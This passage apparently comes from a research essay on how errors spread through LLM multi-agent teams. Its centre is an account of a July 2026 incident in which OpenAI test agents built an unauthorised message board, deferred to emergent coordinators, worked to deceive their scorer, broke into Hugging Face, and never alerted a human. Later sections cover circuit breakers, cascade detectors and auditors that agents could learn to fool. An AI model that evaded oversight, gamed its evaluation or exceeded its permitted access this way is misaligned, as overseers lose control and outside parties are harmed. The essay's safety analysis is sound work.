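Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculated when the benefit of more opinions outweighs the added risk of contagion. To measure the benefit, they assume that an agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and those of its contacts, and that all the answers are independent and equally reliable. If each answer is right 65% of the time, the agent needs 16 contacts to be right 90% of the time.

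On the risk side, as in the model with β and δ, an error multiplies if each carrier produces more than one new carrier on average. With a fixed exposure per link, that average is

R = q · τ · k

where τ is the exposure through each link over the time that the carrier holds the claim, and *q* is the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents and τ at 0.12:

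| Chance of adoption q | Contacts needed for 90% accuracy | Contacts at which errors start to multiply | Range that meets both aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12.5 | none |

If agents defer more readily, there may therefore be no safe number of links. Real teams would probably need more than 16 contacts for the same accuracy, because language models often make the same mistakes. That would narrow the range of safe numbers further.

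Niu and colleagues also tested the risk of adding links, using six agents running on grok-4.3. They planted a false claim in one agent and gave each agent two, four or five contacts. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of the first agent's contacts adopted the claim, which was a third of the contacts in each case. Adding links exposed more agents to the claim without making each one more likely to adopt it.

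That constant third came from the design of the experiment. The prompt gave the false report a stated reliability of 80% and each agent's private source a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. Two of the six private sources were below 80%, and the model always followed the more reliable source. Each agent decided only once, so the test could not show whether hearing from additional honest peers would have changed its decision.

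Repeated requests can cancel some of the protection that a larger group provides. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior*, an agent that declined to share a post had to decide again whenever another of its contacts shared it. If each decision independently has a 10% chance of leading the agent to share, the chance that it shares within five decisions is about 41%. An agent that consults many peers one by one may face the same problem unless it waits for all their answers before deciding.

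### Where the comparison with banks fails

A bank's loss is limited and divided among its creditors, while a false claim reaches every reader in full. Niu and colleagues express this difference mathematically. If a sender must divide a fixed total exposure *b* among its contacts, as a defaulting bank divides a fixed shortfall, then R equals *q* · *b* and doesn't depend on the number of links. Agents could come close to this if each were able to send only a few messages, but an agent that writes to a shared plan or a public message board has no such limit.

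A bank is protected by its capital, which regulators can measure and require more of, and they can also halt trading in a crisis. An agent's only protection is its willingness to check, which varies with the claim and with who makes it. Capital also shrinks with each loss, so a bank that survives one default is weaker when the next one comes, whereas an agent that rejects one false claim may be just as able to reject the next if it still has time to check.

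Gai and Kapadia assumed that each bank lends equally to all its borrowers, and noted that uneven lending leaves a bank exposed to its largest borrowers even when it has many. For an agent, the orchestrator is like a large borrower. If an agent has nine contacts, weights them equally and has a threshold of 0.18, no single contact can push it past that threshold. But if it gives the orchestrator a fifth of the total weight, the orchestrator alone can do so.

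An agent can drop a false claim, while a failed bank in these models stays failed, but agents may recover less often than this difference suggests. Banerjee and Moghaddas added stubborn agents to a group until the others adopted their false claim, then gradually removed the stubborn agents. The false consensus persisted even after they were all gone, because an agent that held the claim and saw its neighbours holding it rarely gave it up. The agents could not check the claims, which concerned future temperatures and commute times, so a group with access to evidence might recover.

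The models have a mixed record even for banks. According to *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), researchers who fit models like Gai and Kapadia's to real lending data usually find little contagion. The review also considers contagion through shared assets, where one bank's forced sales lower the value of every bank's holdings. AI agents are similarly exposed when they run on the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a threshold for contagion between agents that depends on how their network is built, and argues that dividing the agents into separate segments can limit the spread. It also finds that the only ways to counter a flaw shared by all the agents are to prevent it or to end their shared dependence.

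Agents can also bring down a simulated bank without believing anything false. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested groups of agents in bank runs, loan renewals, and crowdfunding, where each agent's choice changed the financial conditions for the others. Collective failures occurred across several model families. In a bank run, a depositor that expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, so more accurate information about what others are doing can make the run worse.

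## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

Most of the experiments on deference described so far were small or closely controlled. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents influenced one another without anyone having planned it. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

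*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines these messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On the same day in August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

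### From a request for help to an attack

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't give access to the flag. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this is true for 30% to 40% of the programs.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many early messages were about honest solutions, but the agents soon put most of their effort into deceiving the program that would score their work. They hoped to find clues about the scoring on Hugging Face, and on 11 July one of them found a way into its systems. Hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to help. According to OpenAI, agents copied four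 private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's computing systems.

Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI began to uncover what had happened only after a security alert on 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

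### How far the agents deferred

One agent became a coordinator without being appointed. It arrived about ten hours after the first message, with the same task as the agent that had started the board but a much larger budget, so the founding agent handed over its notes. The new coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate were about 10% of all assignments sent while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

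Agents that took on the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, and some agents may not have carried out the work they received. Even so, the coordinator reached much of the group without official authority.

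Some agents risked their own tasks for the group in experiments that could reveal how the scoring worked only if an agent endangered its own run. The coordinator assigned "recruiters" to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent that had promised to take part reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective", but then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the results would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent apparently gave in. A second agent, with a very large budget left, also agreed to sacrifice its run after others urged it to. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how either experiment turned out.

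At least one agent put its own task ahead of the group. It had been the first to propose one type of risky experiment and prepared to run it on itself, but cancelled minutes before submitting its work because it judged the danger to its task too great.

The agents also developed commands such as HOLD, GO and VETO. During the attack, one agent asked the others to hold while it prepared the next step, and others reasoned that they should respect the request. In another case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, and another agent then wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents failing to consistently distrust goals from other agents.

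However, the agents did not obey consistently. Agents complained that others were ignoring holds, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead. After an accidental impersonation, some agents began signing important messages, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. This is the clearest sign of influence, though some may have joined only briefly before moving on to other work.

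### Why agents joined, and which ones refused

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and record their apparent reasons. Each agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
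| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment or a division of labour, so direct requests seem to explain a minority of the decisions to join. Most agents thought the attack might help with their own task. They may still have deferred to others in forming that view, because much of what they believed about the scorer had circulated on the board. One agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others may also have followed the majority without writing this down.

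These counts are rough. The AI agents that produced them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, a reviewing agent suggested that a deceptive act was less worrying because the agent responsible had obtained the board's approval.

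Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued to attack but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board to approve or veto it. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent obeyed. Deference can therefore also spread restraint, although the agent that vetoed the email had been the first to find a way into Hugging Face.

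Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents instead took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

### A false consensus about the scorer

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags for a perfect score. But some had read the public paper on ExploitGym and so expected a second check on whether they had found the flags in the intended way. They concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so, as OpenAI notes, days of further work did not improve their scores.

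This was a false consensus. Wijk and colleagues believe that attempts to get around the imagined check accounted for most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack. Agents that had seen the flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to detect that they had. Some warned new arrivals not to look at the flag.

The false belief also made sacrificing a run seem like a small loss. A poisoned agent already had everything it needed to pass, but agents that risked their runs often reasoned that they were poisoned and had little chance of passing anyway.

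The agents got the belief from more than one source. Some read the paper themselves, which makes their shared error a common-cause failure. But the coordinator received the claim in a message from the agent that had started the board, and other agents could read it there too. The claim had some basis. OpenAI says the public version of ExploitGym does check for the intended solution, so the agents had applied an accurate description of one version to another.

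The belief probably lasted because the agents could not easily test it. Agents were scored only after they had submitted their work and stopped running, so an agent that passed could not normally come back to tell the others.

The agents corrected some other false claims much faster. Their computers sometimes crashed and restarted, and an early theory was that they lacked memory. Agents dropped this theory when others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts, others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. The correction rate δ thus seems to have been higher for claims that agents could compare with their own experience. Correction was still unreliable for such claims, since a later forecast that also proved wrong persuaded some agents to rush their plans.

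### Shared causes

Much of the agents' common behaviour could have arisen without any influence between them. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks had the same motive to cheat before they read any messages.

The agents were also near-copies of one another. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it hard to tell whether one agent copied another or had the same idea independently. On 9 July, for example, an agent set up a personal inbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first inbox. Several hours after that, another agent looked at an existing inbox and wrote that it would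 adopt "this new convention".

In May, an agent in a separate training run had searched Hugging Face for a missing file because it reasoned that its task might have come from there. So even the interest in Hugging Face did not depend on the July message board.

Weak safeguards made harmful behaviour more likely in every agent. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the tests without the filters that normally block dangerous requests and with simpler instructions than its products use. In later experiments with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the test setup mattered a great deal, but it does not show how much the agents influenced one another.

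Anderson also raises the possibility that the agents that found the board were unusually open to joining an attack, since agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents took part in the board. The 90% joining rate therefore comes from a selected group and may be far higher than the rate for agents in general.

The timing is the best evidence that messages affected the agents' behaviour. The agents had much the same models, tasks and safeguards on 10 July as on 11 July, yet the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of a successful method appearing on the board. These shared conditions can explain why so many agents were willing to join, but not why hundreds changed their behaviour on the same day.

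However, the discovery that spread that morning was real. Another agent had reproduced it before most of the others joined, and they could try it themselves. Adopting a method that has been shown to work requires much less deference than accepting an unchecked claim.

A direct test would be to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a message board. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test, because OpenAI had shut down the research model after the incident and restricted access to it.

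### Whether training taught the agents to defer

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. A model can start subagents, which carry out parts of its task, and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI says it trained the research model behind most of the incident to improve abilities including persistence and collaboration with other agents.

OpenAI believes this kind of training had an unintended effect. In rare cases during training, agents without the official tool found other ways to communicate. It thinks the agents had generalised from settings in which collaboration helped. Training then reinforced the habit. A later review of one training run that contributed to the research model found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

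That explains why agents might talk to one another, but not why they would obey one another. Anderson reports that OpenAI also believes subagent training played an important role in causing agents to defer. OpenAI's published accounts are less specific. They list "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the incident, but link multi-agent training mainly to the unauthorised communication. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate could explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions. Investigating this was outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI.

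The explanation is plausible because a subagent succeeds by doing what its orchestrator asks, and it may rarely need to consider whether the requester is entitled to ask. On the message board, a confident request from a stranger would look much like a legitimate assignment. But nobody has published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without subagent training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

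Anderson suggests comparing OpenAI's training with Anthropic's, because agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, though he considers that incident less serious. If the training was similar, the two cases together would show how readily it produces this behaviour. If it was very different, subagent training would seem less likely to be the main cause. He would find subagent training a less worrying explanation than agents having learned to collude as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks.

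### The board's return after OpenAI cleared it

Agents had used other message boards before the July one. They had been leaving notes for one another since 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file for its task asked whether any other agent had it. An internal OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to agents that were using an improvised message board in an ExploitGym test, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

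By 4 July, the agents were so active that they caused an outage in the service hosting the board. OpenAI took the service offline and launched a rebuilt version on 6 July, which erased the messages as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. They fixed the security weakness they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents had a new message board on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that they built it using a completely different mechanism, so closing the old route had not been enough to stop them. The first message came less than three days after the rebuilt service went online. Later that day, an agent that did not know about this board started a second one, which became the main board.

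In the model with adoption rate β and correction rate δ, a claim that disappears from every agent stays gone. In this case, agents with the same training and the same impossible tasks could invent a board again even after the messages were erased, and some did so independently. Any quarantine would face the same problem, because deleting the record of a fault does not remove its causes.

The research model may also have retained some memory of the earlier boards. OpenAI notes that it trained the model while agents were already using an unauthorised board. If training rewarded that behaviour, the habit could have survived in the model after OpenAI deleted every message.

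Agents could also influence later agents through material they left behind, even if the two never ran at the same time. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had stored in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access.

### Which premises the incident supports

The incident most strongly supports the premise that a group can act before anyone outside it intervenes. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to it until 20 July. Hugging Face itself cut off access.

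The message board also shows how widely one agent's output can spread through a shared record. One agent's request for help grew into a board with more than a thousand participants, and one agent's discovery redirected hundreds of others. But no single coordinator was essential. The first coordinator's share of assignments had already fallen when the attack began. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the board's most important coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, however, so the drop does not show what removing only the coordinators would have done. At least one new coordinator emerged on 13 July.

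The evidence on deference is mixed. Agents took assignments from a stranger, obeyed vetoes and put their own tasks at risk when others pressed them. But most of those that joined the attack gave reasons of their own, and they had probably begun looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. The premise that agents adopt false claims faster than they drop them fits their belief about the scorer, which lasted for days, but not their theories about restarts, which they often corrected.

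The premise about a faulty agent fits least well. In the threat argument, one member leads a mostly sound group astray, but here hundreds of agents shared the same fault from the start. The agent that founded the board was not unusual, since others had already created a board that day. Removing that agent would probably have changed the details more than the outcome. The false belief about the scorer did not begin with one agent's error either, since any agent that read the paper could reach it alone.

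The incident is therefore weaker evidence that one faulty agent can corrupt a sound group than that communication can make a shared fault more dangerous. By pooling their work, the agents achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

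## Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts an activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. It would automate the kind of stop Hugging Face made in July, when it ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access, a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. A circuit breaker targets the last of the argument's five premises, that the group acts on a false claim before anyone outside the group intervenes. It can keep the agents from acting on the claim even if they still believe it.

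### Four choices in the design

The designer of a breaker has to decide what it measures, at what level it trips, what it stops, and who restarts the activity.

Software engineers use circuit breakers to protect a program that relies on a remote service. While the breaker is closed, requests pass through and the breaker counts failures. Too many failures open it, and it then refuses requests immediately so they don't pile up. After a wait, it becomes half-open and lets through a trial request, which closes the breaker if it succeeds and reopens it if it fails. *Circuit Breakers for AI Agents That Touch Real Systems*, a blog post by negiadventures, gives a sample log for an agent whose planning model was timing out. The breaker opened after four failures, with a limit of 12 seconds per request, and the agent fell back on a simpler request. The breaker tried the model again 45 seconds later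 and closed after two successes.

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index drops 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day.

For the warehouse team, a breaker could count the agents whose work depends on a figure that only one agent has looked up. It could block steps the team cannot undo, such as sending an offer, while drafting continues.

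| Choice | Software | US stock market | Warehouse team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | failed or late requests | fall in the S&P 500 | agents relying on one unchecked figure |
| When it trips | e.g. four failures in a short period | 7%, 13%, 20% | three agents |
| What it stops | requests to one service | all share trading | offers, orders and payments |
| Who restarts | the breaker, after a successful trial | the exchanges, after a fixed time | someone who has looked up the figure again |

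Software and markets can restart on a timer because a short wait often gives a service time to recover or buyers time to arrive. A false parcel count will still be false after 15 minutes, so someone needs to check the count before the warehouse breaker is reset. OpenAI resumed its tests in July before the people leading its response understood the agents' earlier message board, and the agents had a new board the next day.

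A circuit breaker also needs someone with the power to stop every agent. Reid and colleagues point out that a single organisation has this power only while it governs all the agents in the system. If several organisations share a platform, they have to agree on the rules in advance, and on the open internet there is no central authority to impose a halt.

### What each round of delay costs

Suppose one agent starts with a false claim and the number of agents holding it doubles every round. If a circuit breaker trips after three rounds, 8 agents already hold the claim. The number rises to 32 if it trips after five rounds and 1,024 if it trips after ten.

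In practice a breaker usually trips at a level and then takes time to act. If it trips when *m* agents hold the claim and needs *d* more rounds to take effect, it finds

m × gᵈ

holders, where *g* is the growth per round. (In the model with adoption rate β and correction rate δ, early growth is 1 − δ + βρ(A).) With doubling, a breaker that trips at 8 holders and acts two rounds later also finds 32. Lowering the level from 8 to 4 helps exactly as much as acting one round sooner. The result is very sensitive to growth: after five rounds from a single seed, there are about 8 holders if *g* is 1.5 and 243 if it is 3.

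Growth slows once most agents hold the claim, so these figures apply only while the team is much larger than the number of holders. In a team of ten, nearly every agent would hold the claim after five rounds of doubling, so a circuit breaker would protect almost no one at that point.

The delay matters more if agents can take irreversible actions. Over the five rounds, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents work from the false claim, for a total of 31 agent-rounds. If each agent-round has a 2% chance of an irreversible action, such as signing a lease, the chance of at least one before the breaker trips is 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. If the breaker trips after three rounds, the total is 7 agent-rounds and the chance is 13%.

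### Why counting errors misses a false claim

A standard software circuit breaker would not have tripped in the warehouse, because every message arrived on time and in the right format, every calculation ran, and no tool returned an error. Timeouts would not have helped, because wrong answers can arrive on time.

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes a real case with the same weakness, from a study of 147 incidents on a commercial platform whose agents write, test and repair software. An agent assigned to verify others' work made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so none of the platform's error-based safeguards could trip, and the loop ended only when a person stopped the run. Shaikh and colleagues found that agents on the platform mostly failed in this way, through a series of successful actions that no longer changed anything.

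Other agent software often lacks a progress check too. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examined agents that operate programs through windows and menus, and found failures caused by a missing progress check in 26 applications, or 65% of those it examined. In one, taking a screenshot closed the menu that the agent had just opened. The agent reopened the menu, took another screenshot, and could repeat this indefinitely.

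The circuit breakers on the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied now measure progress. One trips after four identical tool calls, and another trips after four turns in which an agent neither learns anything new nor changes a file. Rereading a file counts as learning only if its contents have changed.

Progress checks catch loops, but they can miss a cascade because it looks productive. The warehouse team produced new budgets, lorry prices and lease comparisons all day. To catch this kind of cascade, a breaker has to measure how the agents affect one another.

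### Measuring influence between agents

The detector in *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each pair of agents, how well one agent's activity predicts the other's next behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history would predict. It combines influence through messages, shared memory, tool results and agents' actions into one matrix.

The two largest singular values of this matrix, λ₁ and λ₂, measure the strength of the two main patterns in which influence travels. The detector enters a watch state when λ₁, the sum λ₁ + λ₂, and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ all rise. A higher ratio suggests that separate streams of influence have begun to reinforce one another. The detector declares a fast cascade only when there is also a strong unbroken path between agents and either the ratio changes suddenly or influence is spread over several channels. It declares a slow cascade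 only when the watch condition holds for at least half of a longer period.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested it on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each in four agent frameworks. These are the results for one of them, AutoGen, with every method set to raise false alarms in 5% of harmless cases:

| Method | Attacks caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging one turn at a time | 41.2% | 21.5% |
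| Language model judging the last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| BlindGuard, which looks for anomalies in the communication graph | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |

The comparison suggests that the pattern of influence carries information that single messages lack. Even a judge that read whole transcripts after the run was over caught only 71.3% of attacks. But catching an attack within five turns may still be too late, because there could be 32 holders by then if their number doubled every turn.

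The scenarios were also deliberate attacks. An honest misreading might produce a weaker signal because nobody is pushing it. Agents also influence each other when they all quickly adopt a correct figure, so a team that shares good information fast could set off more false alarms than these tests suggest.

A separate model can also audit the work as it unfolds. The auditor in *AgentForesight* (2026) decides after every step whether to let the team continue or raise an alarm that names the error and the agent responsible. The paper warns that agents whose training overlaps with the auditor's signals could learn to hide serious errors behind reassuring early steps. It recommends checking the auditor's verdicts against records of where information came from and updating the auditor as the agents change.

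For the warehouse, a simpler measure might work better than either. If agents record the source of each figure they use, a program can count how many of them depend on a number that only one agent has looked up. When nine agents rely on one reading of a table, the program can request a second reading before the offer goes out, without having to judge whether the number is right. The count depends on accurate records, however, and an agent that has lost track of where a number came from may list the shared plan as its source.

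### What stock-market halts show

The best-known success of a market circuit breaker was a five-second pause in trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45 that afternoon, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, long-term sellers as a group sold about 80,000 contracts in that time, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

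At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while the price rose. The pause therefore seems to have worked by giving other traders time to step in, even though the original cause was still present.

CME Group, which runs the exchange, compared the E-mini with the shares it tracks. The two fell almost together until the pause. Then the E-mini stopped falling, while the share market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. This comparison is the closest thing to a control group for that day, though CME had an interest in crediting its own system and the two markets differed in other ways. In FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee agree that the pause worked well but say five seconds could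 be too short after major news.

China had the opposite experience. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. Because the limits were only two percentage points apart, investors had good reason to sell after the first halt, before the second closed the market for the day.

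The US limits are further apart. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% limit halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, but the 13% limit never tripped. The index still ended three of those four days more than 7% down, including a 12% fall on the 16th. The halts did not set off a run to the next limit, as they had in China, but we can't know how far prices would have fallen without them.

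In a 1994 model, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier than they otherwise would, which makes prices move more and the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The evidence from real trading is less clear. A 2003 study of daily price limits on the Taiwan Stock Exchange by Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found that prices sped up markedly towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they sped up towards the lower one.

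Agents could rush in the same way if they know a halt is coming. In the July incident, some agents hurried their plans because of a mistaken forecast of when their computers would restart. A designer could reduce this risk by keeping the exact limit secret, or by blocking irreversible steps well before the level that stops everything else.

The market evidence applies only partly to agents. A pause helps a market because traders outside the panic can use it to form their own view of what shares are worth. If every agent in a team has already adopted the parcel count, a pause won't bring in a different view unless the system is designed to do so.

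### What organisations have proposed for agents

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) lists cascading failures as ASI08. It describes the risk as false signals that pass through automated pipelines with growing impact, and says this risk is not theoretical. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses the list to classify 451 incident records. It applies ASI08 whenever a fault spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. This is broader than a cascade between agents, since a fault that one agent carries from one session to the next would also count.

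Most of these remedies are familiar from other software. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the OWASP project, recommends slowing agents down, limiting how often they can make requests and dividing them into segments. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* recommends placing breakers between the planning agent and the agent that carries out the plan. This placement is sensible because a false claim does little damage until someone acts on it. However, PointGuard AI sells such breakers and presents the placement as advice, not a test result.

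Google DeepMind has proposed breakers for whole economies of agents that trade with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests keeping agent markets partly separate from the human economy to limit contagion, but says full separation would make them useless, so some risk of contagion would remain. Three months later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) described a breaker in more detail. It would monitor the rate at which agents create new tools, and watch for sudden increases in transactions between agents or one group taking an abnormal share of resources. The first response would be mild, such as higher transaction costs or a limit on requests from the fastest agents. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

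These measures would probably have caught the agents that flooded the job queue, and might have caught the burst of activity on the July message board. They would have missed the warehouse cascade, in which nobody sent an unusual number of messages. The proposal also does not specify the level at which each measure should trip, which determines how many false alarms it will produce.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a breaker that tracks the pressure on a single agent over time. The paper cites an agent that resisted twelve manipulation attempts in a row and then gave in. When an agent was close to giving in, the breaker would freeze it until a review was complete. The paper leaves the thresholds and monitoring method to later work.

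All of these remain proposals. Shaikh and colleagues have breakers running in production, but their report covers one platform, relies on diagnoses by the team that built it, and has no comparison group. Venkatesh and colleagues ran a controlled test, but only of detection, so it cannot show how much harm a halt would have prevented. A direct test would plant the same false claim in agent teams with and without a breaker and compare what they did next. Shaikh and colleagues have designed a related experiment, on repeated actions and lost work, but have not run it.

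### When a breaker does harm

False alarms are the most obvious drawback. Suppose that one run in a hundred contains a cascade and that a detector performs as CASPIAN did on AutoGen. In 10,000 runs, it would catch about 87 of the 100 cascades and raise about 495 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms would be real. Halting at every alarm would be worthwhile only if stopping a cascade prevented more than about 5.7 times the harm that a needless halt causes, which may be true when agents are signing a lease but probably not when they are editing a draft.

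Shaikh and colleagues found that a circuit breaker can stop agents that are making progress. One of their breakers was meant to stop agents whose repairs weren't working, but it identified each failure by the name of the failed check, which stayed the same however much the agent had fixed. It therefore tripped on the third round every time. In one run, all six components of a program had been complete, but only three remained at the end. One of the lost components had gone from crashing to failing five tests and then two, and needed only a small correction to pass. They recorded twelve incidents in which safeguards blocked correct work. The longest of those measured in turns of blocked writing lasted 107 turns, during which none of the agent's changes were accepted.

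In response, they tested the breakers themselves. They replayed one repair that was converging and another that was stuck, and confirmed that the corrected breaker stopped only the stuck one. The platform now won't start if any of thirteen safeguards rejects a sample of work known to be correct. This check takes about 36 milliseconds. The platform also responds to stalls in stages, and an agent that stalls for the first time can get another round with a stronger model. In one five-hour run, the stall detector fired 23 times without ending any repair that was still making progress.

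A halt can also shift problems elsewhere. In 2010, a second collapse was beginning in individual shares while the E-mini steadied, and in the 2003 blackout, relays protected single lines by shifting their load onto others. If a breaker stops two of the ten warehouse agents, the remaining eight cannot keep up. Stopping only irreversible actions avoids most of this problem because all the agents keep working. But the delayed requests may all arrive at once when the block lifts, so it is safer to let a few through first, as a half-open software breaker does. Repairs can also do damage. On Shaikh's platform, agents once tried to repair five components when only two were faulty, and three that had been working got worse.

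Breakers with the same settings may all trip at once, much as Spanish generators disconnected one after another at similar voltages. negiadventures warns that if the limits are too strict, a brief regional disturbance can open the circuit for everyone. Varying the limits helps, but lets some agents carry on longer than they should. Ten agents that all wait 45 seconds before retrying will also retry together, and may overload the service again. This can be fixed fairly easily by varying the waiting times.

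The hardest objection to answer is that a breaker can become a hub. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents trust the alert and start shutting down systems, so the organisation causes its own outage. A faulty agent that can trip the breaker can stop the whole team without reporting a false parcel count, because the others defer to the alarm.

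One answer is to require two separate alarms before a disruptive halt. If two detectors each caught 86.8% of cascades with 5% false alarms, and their errors were independent, both would fire in about 75 of the 100 cascades and in only about 25 of the 9,900 harmless runs. Three-quarters of the double alarms would be real, though the team would miss 12 more cascades than with one detector. Two detectors built on the same language model would do worse, since they would tend to make the same mistakes. A single alarm could still trigger a quick check, such as looking up the parcel count again.

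## Quarantine and rollback

A circuit breaker can stop the warehouse team from sending its offer, but the wrong parcel count will still be in the plan when the agents restart. Removing it requires quarantine, which isolates a suspect agent, message or record from the rest of the group, and rollback, which restores shared work to its state before the fault entered it.

### What to isolate

Disconnecting a faulty agent prevents it from making new errors but does not correct the errors other agents have already used. If the orchestrator discovers that the first agent misreads tables and disconnects it, the second agent's floor-space figure is still based on the incorrect figure of 40,000 parcels a week. Both numbers remain in the shared plan, and seven agents continue to draft from them.

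| Target of the quarantine | What this stops | What it leaves at work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | its future reports | every existing copy of the count |
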